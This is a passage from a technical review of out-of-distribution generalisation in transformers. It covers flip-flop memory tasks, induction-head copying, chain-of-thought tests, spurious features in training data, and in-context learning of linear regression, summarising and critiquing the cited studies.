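The task has the model remember a single bit, so there is only one possible wrong answer, and it doesn't show which faulty rule produced it. Liu and colleagues found that errors remained, and mostly became more frequent, when they replaced the bit with a symbol from a larger set. In that version, the wrong symbol could show which earlier write or ignored symbol the model had copied.

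Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense sequences was the most effective remedy, and 6 of 25 runs trained this way made no detectable errors. More data from the original distribution reduced errors on sparse sequences but increased them on dense ones.

### Later flip-flop results

Later work has largely solved the task by changing how attention handles position. *PaTH Attention* (2025) starts from rotary encoding, which many current language models use. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between them. *PaTH Attention* replaces this fixed rotation with a transformation that depends on the tokens in between. A one-layer model with this change made no errors on the training distribution or the dense test, and erred on 0.0001 per cent of the sparse test. The rotary model used for comparison erred on 40.3 per cent of the sparse test,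 but also on 6.9 per cent of the training distribution. Because it had not learned the task even on the training distribution, part of its sparse error is not an OOD failure.

*TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem because all its models, which had four layers each, were perfect on the training distribution. It compares a new design with eight existing ones. The new design removes every token whose score falls below a threshold before it applies the softmax, and measures distance only over the remaining tokens. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over four runs for the new design and five of the others.

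| How the model represents position | Training density | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit encoding | 100 | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Learned vector for each position | 100 | 27.4 | 90.6 |
| Learned bias for each distance | 100 | 41.2 | 70.5 |
| Rotary encoding | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |
| Gate that discounts older tokens | 100 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Threshold and relative distance | 100 | 100 | 100 |

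These designs cannot be distinguished by their performance on the training distribution, and they rank differently under the two shifts. A researcher who ran only the sparse test would consider the model without position encoding almost flawless. Some averages also combine runs with very different results. The 41.2 in the third row has a standard deviation of 47 points, so the four runs cannot all have been near 41.

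Opper and colleagues count a sequence as right only if the whole output matches, which may make some failures look more complete than they are. If the match must include all of the roughly 115 reads in a dense sequence, a model that gets 94.5 per cent of reads right would score only about 0.15 per cent, assuming independent errors.

In another test, Opper and colleagues asked models for the symbol right after either the first or the last occurrence of a trigger. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 500. The rotary model scored 99 per cent for the first occurrence and 38 per cent for the last. Both tasks used the same input lengths, so length alone cannot explain the gap. The model seems to find the triggers but choose the wrong one.

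### Copying and the sudden appearance of OOD accuracy

The flip-flop studies use a distribution shift to expose errors in trained models. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) instead tracks accuracy on a shifted test throughout training. Each 64-token sequence contains a random segment twice, surrounded by random filler, so the model can predict the second copy from the first. In training, the segment has 10 to 19 tokens, and some tokens are much more common than others. In the OOD test, the segment has 25 tokens, and all 64 tokens in the vocabulary are equally common.

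A transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs learned in two phases. It first learned which tokens were common and predicted the most common one regardless of the sequence. This lowered the error on the training distribution but not on the OOD test, where that guess is right only 1 time in 64. Later, the error on both fell abruptly as the model learned to copy. A one-layer transformer trained on the same data never left the first phase.

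Song and colleagues also measured the overlap between the ten main directions in which the first layer's head writes to the residual stream and the ten main directions that the second layer's head reads when it computes attention scores. This overlap jumped at the same time as OOD accuracy, as expected if a previous-token head and an induction head had formed a circuit. The timing does not prove that the circuit caused the improvement, but the failure of the one-layer model is further evidence that it did.

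The test used by Song and colleagues changes token frequencies and segment length together, so it cannot show how much each shift matters. The longer segments also make the test easier in one respect. After training, the OOD error was lower than the in-distribution error, which Song and colleagues attribute to the stronger signal from a longer repeat. For example, the first token of a repeat is unpredictable under any rule, and it makes up 10 per cent of a 10-token segment but 4 per cent of a 25-token one. An OOD score close to the in-distribution score can therefore conceal a real loss if the shifted inputs are easier.

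In a separate sweep, Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool and varied its size. With fewer than about 740 segments, the model did not learn to copy new ones within 20,000 steps, although it could memorise a small pool. More varied training data favoured the general rule, as more varied gap lengths did in the work of Kawata and colleagues.

Song and colleagues then looked for the same structure in pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion. The tasks required the models to infer the meaning of unfamiliar symbols from the prompt. They report that success again depended on early and late layers working together, and propose that the layers pass information through a shared set of directions in the residual stream. Nobody outside the developers can say exactly how a prompt differs from these models' training data, so the tests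 are not strictly sweeps.

### Chain of thought under shifted inputs

A language model's *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. Experimenters can check these steps as well as the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained models on short strings of letters and two operations. Operation $f_1$ moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and $f_2$ moves the first letter of the string to the end. The model had to apply two operations in order and write out the intermediate string.

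The models reproduced the whole output exactly in 100 per cent of cases when the test used the trained combinations of operations, in 0.01 per cent when it used new combinations of those operations, and in none when it included an operation absent from training. The last result is not very informative, because if no training example contains $f_2$, the data don't determine what $f_2$ does, so no rule the model could have learned would reliably give the right answer.

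The new combinations are a fairer test. A model trained on every pairing except $f_2$ followed by $f_2$ was then tested on that pairing. It got the intermediate steps right in 100 per cent of cases but the answer right in only 0.01 per cent. Zhao and colleagues attribute such errors to the model following the most similar combination from training. This fits the result, because a model that applied $f_2$ and then $f_1$ would get the first step right and the second wrong.

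The opposite error, a right answer with wrong intermediate steps, is easier to miss. A model trained only on $f_1$ followed by $f_2$ got every answer right when asked for the reverse order, but every intermediate step wrong. A model that kept to the trained order would produce this pattern, because these operations give the same result in either order. For example, ABCD becomes OPQN through NOPQ if $f_1$ comes first and through BCDA if $f_2$ does. Scoring only the answers would make generalisation look perfect.

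Zhao and colleagues also varied length and format. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three and five, and in some examples their outputs had letters added or removed to match the trained length. Models trained on a fixed number of operations failed when that number changed. When the query was corrupted, inserting a stray token hurt performance more than deleting or replacing one.

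They support their interpretation with a theorem that bounds the test error by the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. This is only an upper limit, so it cannot predict that a model will fail. It is also uninformative when no test input could have occurred in training, because the distance is then at its maximum of 1 and the bound is at least twice the largest possible loss.

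The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Models quickly learned the new operations after further training in which only about 0.015 per cent of examples showed them. This suggests that the original data did not determine how to handle these operations, and that the architecture was capable of handling them. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Fine-tuning on such narrow data tests what the models learned from that data more than how they reason in other settings.

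### Density and support in program synthesis

The flip-flop tests changed how often certain inputs occur, while many of the chain-of-thought tests used inputs that training excluded. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study both kinds of change in one task. They call the first a shift in density and the second a shift in support, where the support is the set of inputs that can occur. Their transformers receive 1,000 input–output pairs of an unknown arithmetic function and must write a program that computes it. The programs combine a variable $x$ with up to six operators, such as addition, division or sine. Removing duplicates and invalid programs leaves about seven million.

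Voigt and colleagues placed every program on two maps, one based on the structure of its code and the other on the shape of the function it computes. To vary the density of the training data, they drew three training sets of a million programs each. One was spread evenly over the code map, one over the function map, and one over distinct functions and the different programs that compute them. They tested each trained model on all three distributions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single attempt.

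| Training set spread over | Distinct functions and programs (test) | Function shapes (test) | Code structures (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct functions and programs | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Function shapes | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Code structures | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

A comparison along a row mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the test set, so it helps to also compare models down a column, where only the training data change. The model trained on function shapes was the best in the middle column and the worst in the other two, so its drop from 30.5 to about 10 per cent reflects its training as well as the difficulty of the tests.

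For the support shift, Voigt and colleagues trained models only on programs near the centre of a map and tested them on the outer fifth. On the map of function shapes, the models solved 13.1 per cent of problems in both regions. On the map of code structures, they solved 18.8 per cent near the centre and 13.0 per cent outside it. This is a drop of 5.8 percentage points, which Voigt and colleagues describe in relative terms as over 30 per cent. Each figure comes from 1,000 test programs, so the margin of error on the difference between two figures is about 3 points. The drop on the map of code structures is therefore larger than chance would explain, while the equal scores on the map of function shapes rule out only a gap of more than about 3 points.

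The support test lacks the control that the columns of the table provide. Programs with unusual structures may be harder for any model to find, and training a model on the outer region would show how much harder. Voigt and colleagues also report that the shifted problems their models solved tended to be closer to a training example than those they failed. They interpret this as a sign that the models retrieve and blend known programs instead of composing new ones. However, a model that composed programs imperfectly might show the same pattern, and they do not analyse which wrong programs the models wrote. The results show how training data affect coverage, but they do not identify a rule that works in training and fails elsewhere, because even the best model failed on about 70 per cent of problems from its own training distribution.

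### Properties that nobody varied

A sweep tests only the properties that someone thought to vary. If the flip-flop tests had included only sparse sequences, the model without position encoding would have passed with 99.97 per cent, and adding more sparse sequences would never have revealed its failure on dense ones. The $3/n$ bound doesn't protect against this, because it applies only to the distribution from which the test sequences were drawn.

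Testing every combination of properties is not feasible either. With ten properties at five levels each, it would take $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, test conditions, while a sweep that changes one property at a time needs only about 50. But that sweep misses any rule that fails only when two properties change together. For example, a head might work on long inputs and on inputs with many writes, but fail on long inputs with many writes. Experimenters can avoid part of this search by planting a spurious feature in the training data, since they then know which property to vary.

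## Experiments with planted spurious features

Experimenters plant a spurious feature by giving the training inputs a cue that indicates the right answer in a chosen share of cases. At test time, they randomize the cue or reverse it so that it usually indicates a wrong answer. If nothing else about the inputs has changed, any clear drop in accuracy comes from the model's reliance on the cue.

Take a model that must say whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Each training string begins with a marker, "odd" or "even", that is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose the model outputs the marker on a share $u$ of inputs and computes the answer correctly on the rest. If the marker is right on a share $r$ of test inputs, and the model relies on it equally often whether it is right or wrong, the model's accuracy is

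$$(1-u) + ur$$

The table applies this formula to three invented models and adds a fourth that ignores the marker but sometimes makes mistakes. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Invented model | Marker right 95% of the time | Marker random | Marker right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always computes the answer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Computes it, with 2% random errors | 98 | 98 | 98 |
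| Outputs the marker on 40% of inputs | 98 | 80 | 62 |
| Always outputs the marker | 95 | 50 | 5 |

The first column cannot distinguish the second model from the third, because the test strings have the same bias as the training strings. For the third model, that test overstates accuracy on unbiased strings by 18 points. Testing the models at several values of $r$ would reveal the difference, because the slope of accuracy against $r$ is $u$, the share of inputs on which the model relies on the marker.

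Deleting the marker would be a worse test than randomising it. The training data contained no strings without a marker, so the model might fail on one for that reason alone. The test is also more informative when there are more possible answers. With only two, every error on a string with a wrong marker matches the marker, whatever caused the error. With ten, repeated errors that match the marker are clear evidence that the model relies on it.

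A test can be OOD in one respect and still share the training bias. If the experimenter doubles the length of the strings but leaves the marker right 95 per cent of the time, the model that always outputs the marker scores 95 per cent and seems to have generalised to longer strings. In *Statistical Bias Leads to Overestimated OOD Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Kirk (2026) looked for such overestimates in sequence-to-sequence transformers by introducing statistical biases into several synthetic tasks and varying their presence. The models relied heavily on the biases, which made their OOD generalisation look better than it was. As the formula shows, the size of an overestimate depends on the model's reliance on the feature and the feature's strength in the test, so a figure from one task would not apply to another.

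Planting a feature can also change the training data in unintended ways. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a control for this in experiments on image classifiers. The experimenters gave each image an extra channel whose pixels were either all on or all off. In the control dataset, this channel was unrelated to the label. They duplicated some examples to make a second dataset in which the channel and label were correlated. Both datasets contained the same distinct images in different proportions, so the proportions alone could explain why networks trained on the second relied more on the extra channel.

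### Why training finds the feature first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small two-layer network without attention learns a planted feature before the intended rule. An input is a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two values differ. The third value is the planted feature, which agrees with the label except in a share $\lambda$ of cases.

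Neither of the first two values predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third value predicts the label on its own, and its weight grows exponentially early in training. Once the network fits the majority of examples by a wide margin, those examples contribute little to further learning, and the intended rule stays suppressed. If $\lambda$ shrinks quickly enough as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on inputs where the planted feature is right and zero where it is wrong. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the intended rule without the planted feature.

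The proof does not cover transformers, but planted correlations affect large pretrained ones too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* studies sentence patterns that occur mostly with one subject area. Using synthetic training data, it finds that this correlation can make OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters perform worse on questions that test knowledge of entities.

### Logic problems with built-in statistics

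Some tasks contain spurious features that nobody planted. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an earlier transformer language model, on logic problems. Each problem gives facts, rules and a query, and the model must classify the query as provable or not. For example, given the fact A and the rules "A implies B" and "A and B imply C", C is provable in two steps. BERT was almost perfect on problems from the generator used for training but failed on problems that another generator drew from the same space. Zhang and colleagues also showed that some setting of BERT's parameters would solve every problem in that space, so the failure was not due to a limit of the architecture.

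The statistical features come from the logic of the problems. A problem with more rules has more ways to prove a query, so the number of rules predicts the answer even when the generator picks everything at random. Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing all such features from the data at once is infeasible.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, return to these generators and try to weaken many features at once. They call a feature *superficial* if it can be found by simple counting, such as the number of rules, and *structural* if it takes further computation, such as the shape of the graph that the rules form. They first balance the problems by depth, which is the number of rounds of deduction needed to prove the query or, if it is unprovable, to run out of new conclusions. An earlier balancing method had left most unprovable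 problems shallow, so depth helped predict the answer.

They then make a modified copy of each problem with the opposite answer. To make a provable query unprovable, their program removes rules or facts until the proof breaks, and usually replaces each removed rule with one that has the same conclusion but useless premises. In the example above, replacing "A implies B" with "D implies B" would make C unprovable without changing the number of rules or the number of times C appears. To make an unprovable query provable, the program adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion.

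The table shows how this changed the correlations between several features and the answer in randomly generated problems. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Feature | Type | Original problems | Modified copies | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | Superficial | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Times the query appears | Superficial | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
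| Rules that conclude the query | Superficial | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | Structural | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |
| Branching of the graph | Structural | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |

The procedure almost eliminated some correlations but left most of the one with the ratio of rules to facts.

Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer transformers on random problems and tested them on problems from the second generator, which builds rules in ordered levels. Balancing helped most when the models also learned to write out a chain of thought. In those models, it raised accuracy on answers given without written steps by 7.1 points for problems of the trained size and depth, and by 9.2 points for deeper ones. Without the chain-of-thought training, the change at the trained size and depth was −0.6 points, with an uncertainty of 7.8. They suggest that a model may have no usable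 learning signal once the easy correlations disappear. Balancing also doubles the amount of data, but they report that it generally helps when they control for the training budget.

The balanced models were still far from following the intended rule everywhere. At depth 5, eight-layer models with all the improvements scored 97 per cent on random problems and 69 per cent on problems from the other generator, where guessing would score about 50. Leftover spurious features or limited capacity could explain this difference. Models with up to 128 layers closed the gap between direct answers and chain of thought on problems up to depth 6. In principle, eight layers are enough for six rounds of deduction at one round per layer, but training may not produce that solution.

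### When the prefix reveals the answer

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a path-star task in which the spurious feature comes from the training method. The input describes a graph with several arms extending from one start node, listing its links in random order. It then gives the start node and the end of one arm, and the model must write out the path between them. The model's only real choice is which arm to enter, and it has to trace the arm back from its end to choose correctly.

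Ordinary next-token training uses *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token of the path after seeing all the correct earlier ones. From the second step on, the correct prefix already shows which arm to follow. The model can ignore the destination and just look up the prefix's last node in the list and copy the node it links to, a rule much like induction. Once it has learned this lookup, only the first step still produces a loss, and that one token gives little help in learning to trace a whole arm.

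With five arms and four nodes to predict, a model that guesses the first step and looks up the rest gets 80 per cent of tokens right under teacher forcing. When it has to write the path itself, it chooses the wrong arm four times out of five. The graphs come from the same distribution in both cases, so testing many graphs could miss the problem if the experimenter always supplied the correct prefix.

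Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models learned the task when they wrote the path backwards, because every step from the end of an arm is a simple lookup. Later researchers tried new architectures, including one with separate encoders for forward and backward context. Standard transformers have since learned the original task when researchers changed the training supervision, so the failure does not show that the architecture or next-token prediction is inadequate.

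### Changing the mixture of training examples

Reversing the path changes the model's target output. Another remedy keeps the task the same and changes how often each kind of example occurs. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study its effect in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model receives the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains that point. It may write other points first, and it earns a reward only if it reaches the right end.

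A model can earn almost the maximum reward with two different algorithms. It can walk forward one link at a time, or wander back and forth along the correct chain until it happens to reach the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to the forward walk if enough examples start near the end of a chain. The model then solves problems from any starting point, including points farther from the end than any it trained on. If the share of these easy examples vanishes, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

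Easy examples probably matter because an untrained model can often get them right by chance. If it picks the right next point with probability 0.3, it completes a one-step walk 30 per cent of the time and a ten-step walk about 6 times in a million. Easy examples reward the correct step often enough for training to strengthen it, and the same step then works on longer chains.

The theorem covers one attention layer without a softmax and assumes the model never writes the same point twice in a row. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that the main effects persist in experiments that relax these assumptions, and that experiments with Qwen language models on mathematics support the theory. No single kind of mixture suits every task, since short chains help here but short gaps strengthen the positional shortcut in the copying task of Kawata and colleagues.

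Adding a small share of discriminating inputs is a more direct remedy, but learning from them may lower the loss only slightly. Suppose the marker in the odd-or-even task is right 99 per cent of the time. A model that gives each answer a probability of one half has an average loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. A model that relies only on the marker, and gives the answer it indicates a probability of 99 per cent, has an average loss of 0.056. A model can therefore remove 92 per cent of the loss without learning anything about the intended rule.

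The model may also remove the remaining loss by memorising the exceptions instead of learning the rule. It can do this if it repeatedly sees the same 10,000 examples, including the 100 exceptions. Bayat et al. argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that networks often fit the majority with a simple explanation and memorise the rest, so training no longer pushes them to learn a robust pattern. Fresh exceptions at every step would prevent this, so varying the exceptions may matter more than making them common. LaBonte and Muthukumar, who use fresh examples throughout, have preliminary evidence that their network eventually learns the intended rule if the share of exceptions stays constant. The network still keeps the spurious feature in a separate group of units.

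The required share of relevant examples also depends on what the model has already learned. Zhao and colleagues' models learned new operations from a tiny share of such examples, while most of Liu and colleagues' flip-flop models still made errors after training that regularly included unusual sequences.

Adding training data can introduce a new spurious feature. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) describes adding shifted numbers to the training data so that a model would treat every digit position alike. The model got 99.7 per cent of ten-digit sums right when the numbers were shifted like those in training, but 81 per cent when they were drawn uniformly. The paper attributes the drop to correlations between positions that the added data created.

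### A rule with one entry missing

A model may not need to see the answer to a discriminating input. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers on a row of binary cells that all update at once. In the main example, a cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray removed one of these patterns from the training loss wherever it occurred.

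If the missing pattern is 111, the correct next value is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (011, 101 and 110) all give 0. A method that predicts from the most similar examples therefore gives the wrong answer, and Gray proves this for several such methods. The transformers still recovered the missing entry in 8 of 80 runs with 50 passes through the training data. With 220 passes, they succeeded in 47 of 60 runs on the patterns they had failed to recover at first.

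The models never received the missing value as a target, but they did receive evidence about it. Each model predicted four steps in a row, using its own predictions as input to the next step. A wrong value for the missing pattern at one step led to wrong values in other cells at the next, and those cells counted towards the loss. The wrong rule therefore produced errors in training, unlike the midpoint shortcut in the copying task.

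Gray tested this account with controls on a rule with five-cell neighbourhoods, in which 8 of 32 patterns were missing. All ten runs succeeded when the model passed its predicted probabilities from one step to the next. When Gray rounded the predictions to 0 or 1 between steps, so that training had to approximate the gradients, one run in ten succeeded. No runs succeeded with single-step prediction, and accuracy on the missing patterns was 63.1 per cent, about the same as always guessing their most common value.

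The single-step control is less informative than it looks. According to Gray's analysis of the three-cell rule, two steps of data determine the missing value but one step does not. If the same holds for the five-cell rule, no learner could reliably succeed with one step. The comparison with rounding is more useful because it keeps the later steps available and only worsens the learning signal. The proof that similarity must fail applies to the three-cell rule, but the most reliable results, ten successes out of ten, come from the five-cell rule.

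In a second experiment, Gray held out one of 49 ordered pairs of operators on integers, such as XOR followed by OR. The models inferred the held-out pair from example numbers more accurately than every similarity-based baseline. Training had included each of the pair's operators in the same position with six other partners. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, models trained on three of the four pairings of two operations almost always failed on the fourth. The tasks differ in many ways, so the greater variety of pairings is only one possible reason for Gray's better result.

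Two other controls support the claim that Gray's models had learned the operators. Replacing the operator symbols with arbitrary letters did not eliminate the effect. When Gray changed the numbers so that they implied a different second operator, the models usually named the new operator and left the first unchanged. One weakness is that Gray kept the checkpoint of each model that did best on an evaluation set. If that set included the held-out pair, the selection used information about the pair that training had withheld, and the accuracies would be somewhat too high, although selection alone could not produce a skill that no checkpoint had.

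### After one feature is gone

Suppose that strings in the odd-or-even task carry two markers, each right 95 per cent of the time, and the experimenter makes the first one random in training. A model that always outputs the second marker scores the same whatever the first marker is, so a sweep over the first marker gives a slope of zero, as it would for a model that follows the intended rule.

The balanced feature may still be useful to the model. Suppose a marker is right in 95 per cent of the original examples and in 5 per cent of an equal number of modified copies. Overall it is right half the time, so its correlation with the answer is zero. But a model that can tell the copies from the originals can still score 95 per cent by following the marker in the originals and reversing it in the copies. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that a transformer could exploit their data in this way, and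 that some complex structural features still correlate with the answer.

Testing on another generator's problems is a partial safeguard because it changes many features, including some that nobody listed, but not all of them. In Vompa and Tammet's original data, the ratio of rules to facts correlates with the answer at −0.139 for random problems and 0.437 for the other generator's problems, so a model that relied on this ratio would do worse after the switch. The number of rules correlates positively with the answer in both, at 0.277 and 0.416, so a model that used it could score better on the second generator's problems without any deduction.

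## Sweeps that test how models learn from examples in the prompt

A transformer can also infer a pattern from examples in its prompt and apply it to a new input without changing its parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The model's rule is then an estimation method, and a sweep over the statistics of the examples can help identify it. Linear regression suits such sweeps because it has several standard solution methods, and each gives an exact numerical answer for any prompt.

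*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes the usual set-up. A prompt contains pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ followed by a new input $x$. Each $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ for a hidden vector $w$ that changes from prompt to prompt. The model must predict $w \cdot x$. Researchers call each $w$ a task.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that ordinary least squares, like a transformer, turns a set of examples into predictions. But a transformer learns its method by minimising its average error over a distribution of prompts, so the method may not suit a different distribution.

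### Four candidate rules

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs in the prompt and $y$ the list of their outputs. Three of the candidates estimate $w$ as follows:

$$\hat w_{\text{LS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y, \qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y, \qquad \hat w_{\text{GD}} = \frac{\eta}{N} X^\top y$$

Least squares picks the vector that minimises the total squared error on the examples. Ridge regression also penalises long vectors. If the outputs contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the entries of $w$ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, then $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ gives the lowest expected error. The third estimate comes from one step of gradient descent from $\hat w = 0$ with learning rate $\eta$.

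The fourth candidate applies when every training prompt uses one of $M$ fixed vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$. A Bayesian estimator averages these vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{Bayes}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i p_i}, \qquad p_i = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Suppose each input is a single number, always 1 or −1 in training, and $w$ is always 2 or −2. Let $\eta = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. The table gives each rule's estimate of $w$ from two examples whose outputs happen to contain no noise.

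| Rule | Training prompt: (1, 2), (−1, −2) | Inputs doubled: (2, 4), (−2, −4) | Unseen $w$: (1, 3), (−1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Least squares | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ridge | 1.78 | 1.94 | 2.67 |
| One gradient step | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Bayesian average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the inputs makes the gradient step's estimate wrong, because $X^\top y$ grows with the square of the inputs while the learning rate stays fixed. The Bayesian average fails on an unseen $w$ because it can only return a mixture of 2 and −2. Ridge's estimate is slightly too low on all three prompts, but the gap shrinks with more examples, and with 40 training examples it estimates 1.99.

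Other shifts also distinguish the rules. If inputs have several entries and one of them becomes more variable than in training, the gradient step overestimates the weight on that entry, while least squares corrects for the change. If test outputs are noisier than training outputs, a model with a fixed $\lambda$ does worse than ridge regression with $\lambda$ matched to the new noise. Doubling $w$, however, doubles the estimates of least squares, ridge and the gradient step, so it doesn't distinguish them.

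Short prompts from the training distribution can sometimes distinguish one gradient step from least squares without a distribution shift. With random inputs, one gradient step comes close to least squares only when the prompt has many more examples than the inputs have dimensions.

### The gradient-descent claim

The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent comes mainly from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts with linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. If position $i$ has key $x_i$ and value $y_i$, and the query is the new input $x$, the layer outputs $\sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x)$. Multiplying this sum by $\eta/N$ gives exactly the prediction after one gradient step.

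Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer on prompts with ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions. Least squares would make no error on these prompts, but the layer did, so it was not computing least squares. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step at the best learning rate. When they varied the scale of the inputs and the scale of $w$, the layer's loss stayed close to that of the gradient step, even where both rose quickly. Matching errors are stronger evidence of a shared method than matching successes, because a better method would not make the same errors.

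After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched the hand-built ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets had the same loss. The evidence for this one-layer model therefore covers its internal computation as well as its outputs.

The match is looser for deeper models. Five linear layers did better than five steps of gradient descent and behaved like GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs to correct for the loss being steeper in some directions than in others. To get this match, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune ten extra parameters, and averaging the weights now raised the loss. Models with softmax attention and normalisation agreed less well with the construction.

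Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, tested transformers closer to the standard design, with softmax attention and MLPs. They measured the average squared difference between a model's predictions and those of each candidate rule. On noiseless problems in eight dimensions, the closest rule was one gradient step for models with one layer, ridge regression for models with two to four, and least squares for models with eight or more.

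Akyürek and colleagues note that one gradient step, though the closest candidate for the one-layer models, approximated them poorly in absolute terms. Their 16-layer model matched least squares much better, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, many vectors fit perfectly, and the model's predictions agreed with the shortest one, which is also what least squares returns by convention. When the outputs were noisy, the best match was ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ at every noise level they tried.

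Given these results, gradient descent describes one linear layer well, but not transformers in general. *When Can In-Context Learning Generalize Out of Task Distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Fu and colleagues that transformers must instead use second-order methods, which take curvature into account. Although GD++ is named after gradient descent, it also corrects for curvature, so the two accounts of deep models are similar in this respect.

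### The number and spread of training tasks

These studies drew their training prompts from an unlimited supply of tasks. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the supply to $M$ eight-dimensional tasks and varied $M$. The Bayesian average over those tasks then gives the lowest possible training loss, while ridge regression is best on new tasks from the full normal distribution.

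With up to about 64 training tasks, their eight-layer transformer matched the Bayesian average on training tasks and did much worse than ridge regression on new ones. As the number of training tasks $M$ rose, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues place a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More prompts per task brought the model closer to the Bayesian average below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it.

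Above the threshold, the model generalises because it doesn't fully minimise its training loss. If it did, it would follow the Bayesian average and lose accuracy on new tasks. Consistent with this, a stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, while extra layers or longer vectors raised it. The threshold therefore depends on the model and its training as well as the data.

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so the models mainly had to fill gaps between tasks they had seen. Goddard and colleagues instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. Their tasks were vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere. They trained each model only on vectors within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, a region called a cap, and increased $\phi$ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They then tested the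 models on tasks from narrow bands covering the whole sphere.

Models trained on caps below about 120° did well inside the cap, but their performance worsened outside it. Above 120°, the error was low and nearly the same inside and outside the cap. With noisy outputs, the transition moved to about 135°. The exact Bayesian estimator for a cap gives no weight to vectors outside it, so the models trained on caps above the transition also generalised by departing from the best solution for their training distribution.

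In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers 94 per cent of the sphere's surface, so models near the transition had to extrapolate only to the remaining 6 per cent. Coverage does not explain the transition's location, however, because the transition was also near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers 75 per cent. It stayed near 120° in models with two, three and ten layers. Goddard and colleagues offer no theory of why the transition occurs at this angle.

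Models on either side of the transition made different errors. With few examples in the prompt, models trained on small caps beat least squares inside their cap because they had learned which vectors were likely. Models trained on large caps performed much like least squares, except that least squares reaches zero error after ten noiseless examples and these models did not.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of tasks and the angle together, using 480 models with 4 to 2,048 tasks each. Some models failed even on new tasks inside their cap, some succeeded only inside it, and some succeeded everywhere. Models needed both enough tasks and a wide enough cap to succeed everywhere. Varying only the number of tasks, at a small angle, would have revealed the improvement on new tasks inside the cap but missed the failure outside it.

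### Changing the scale

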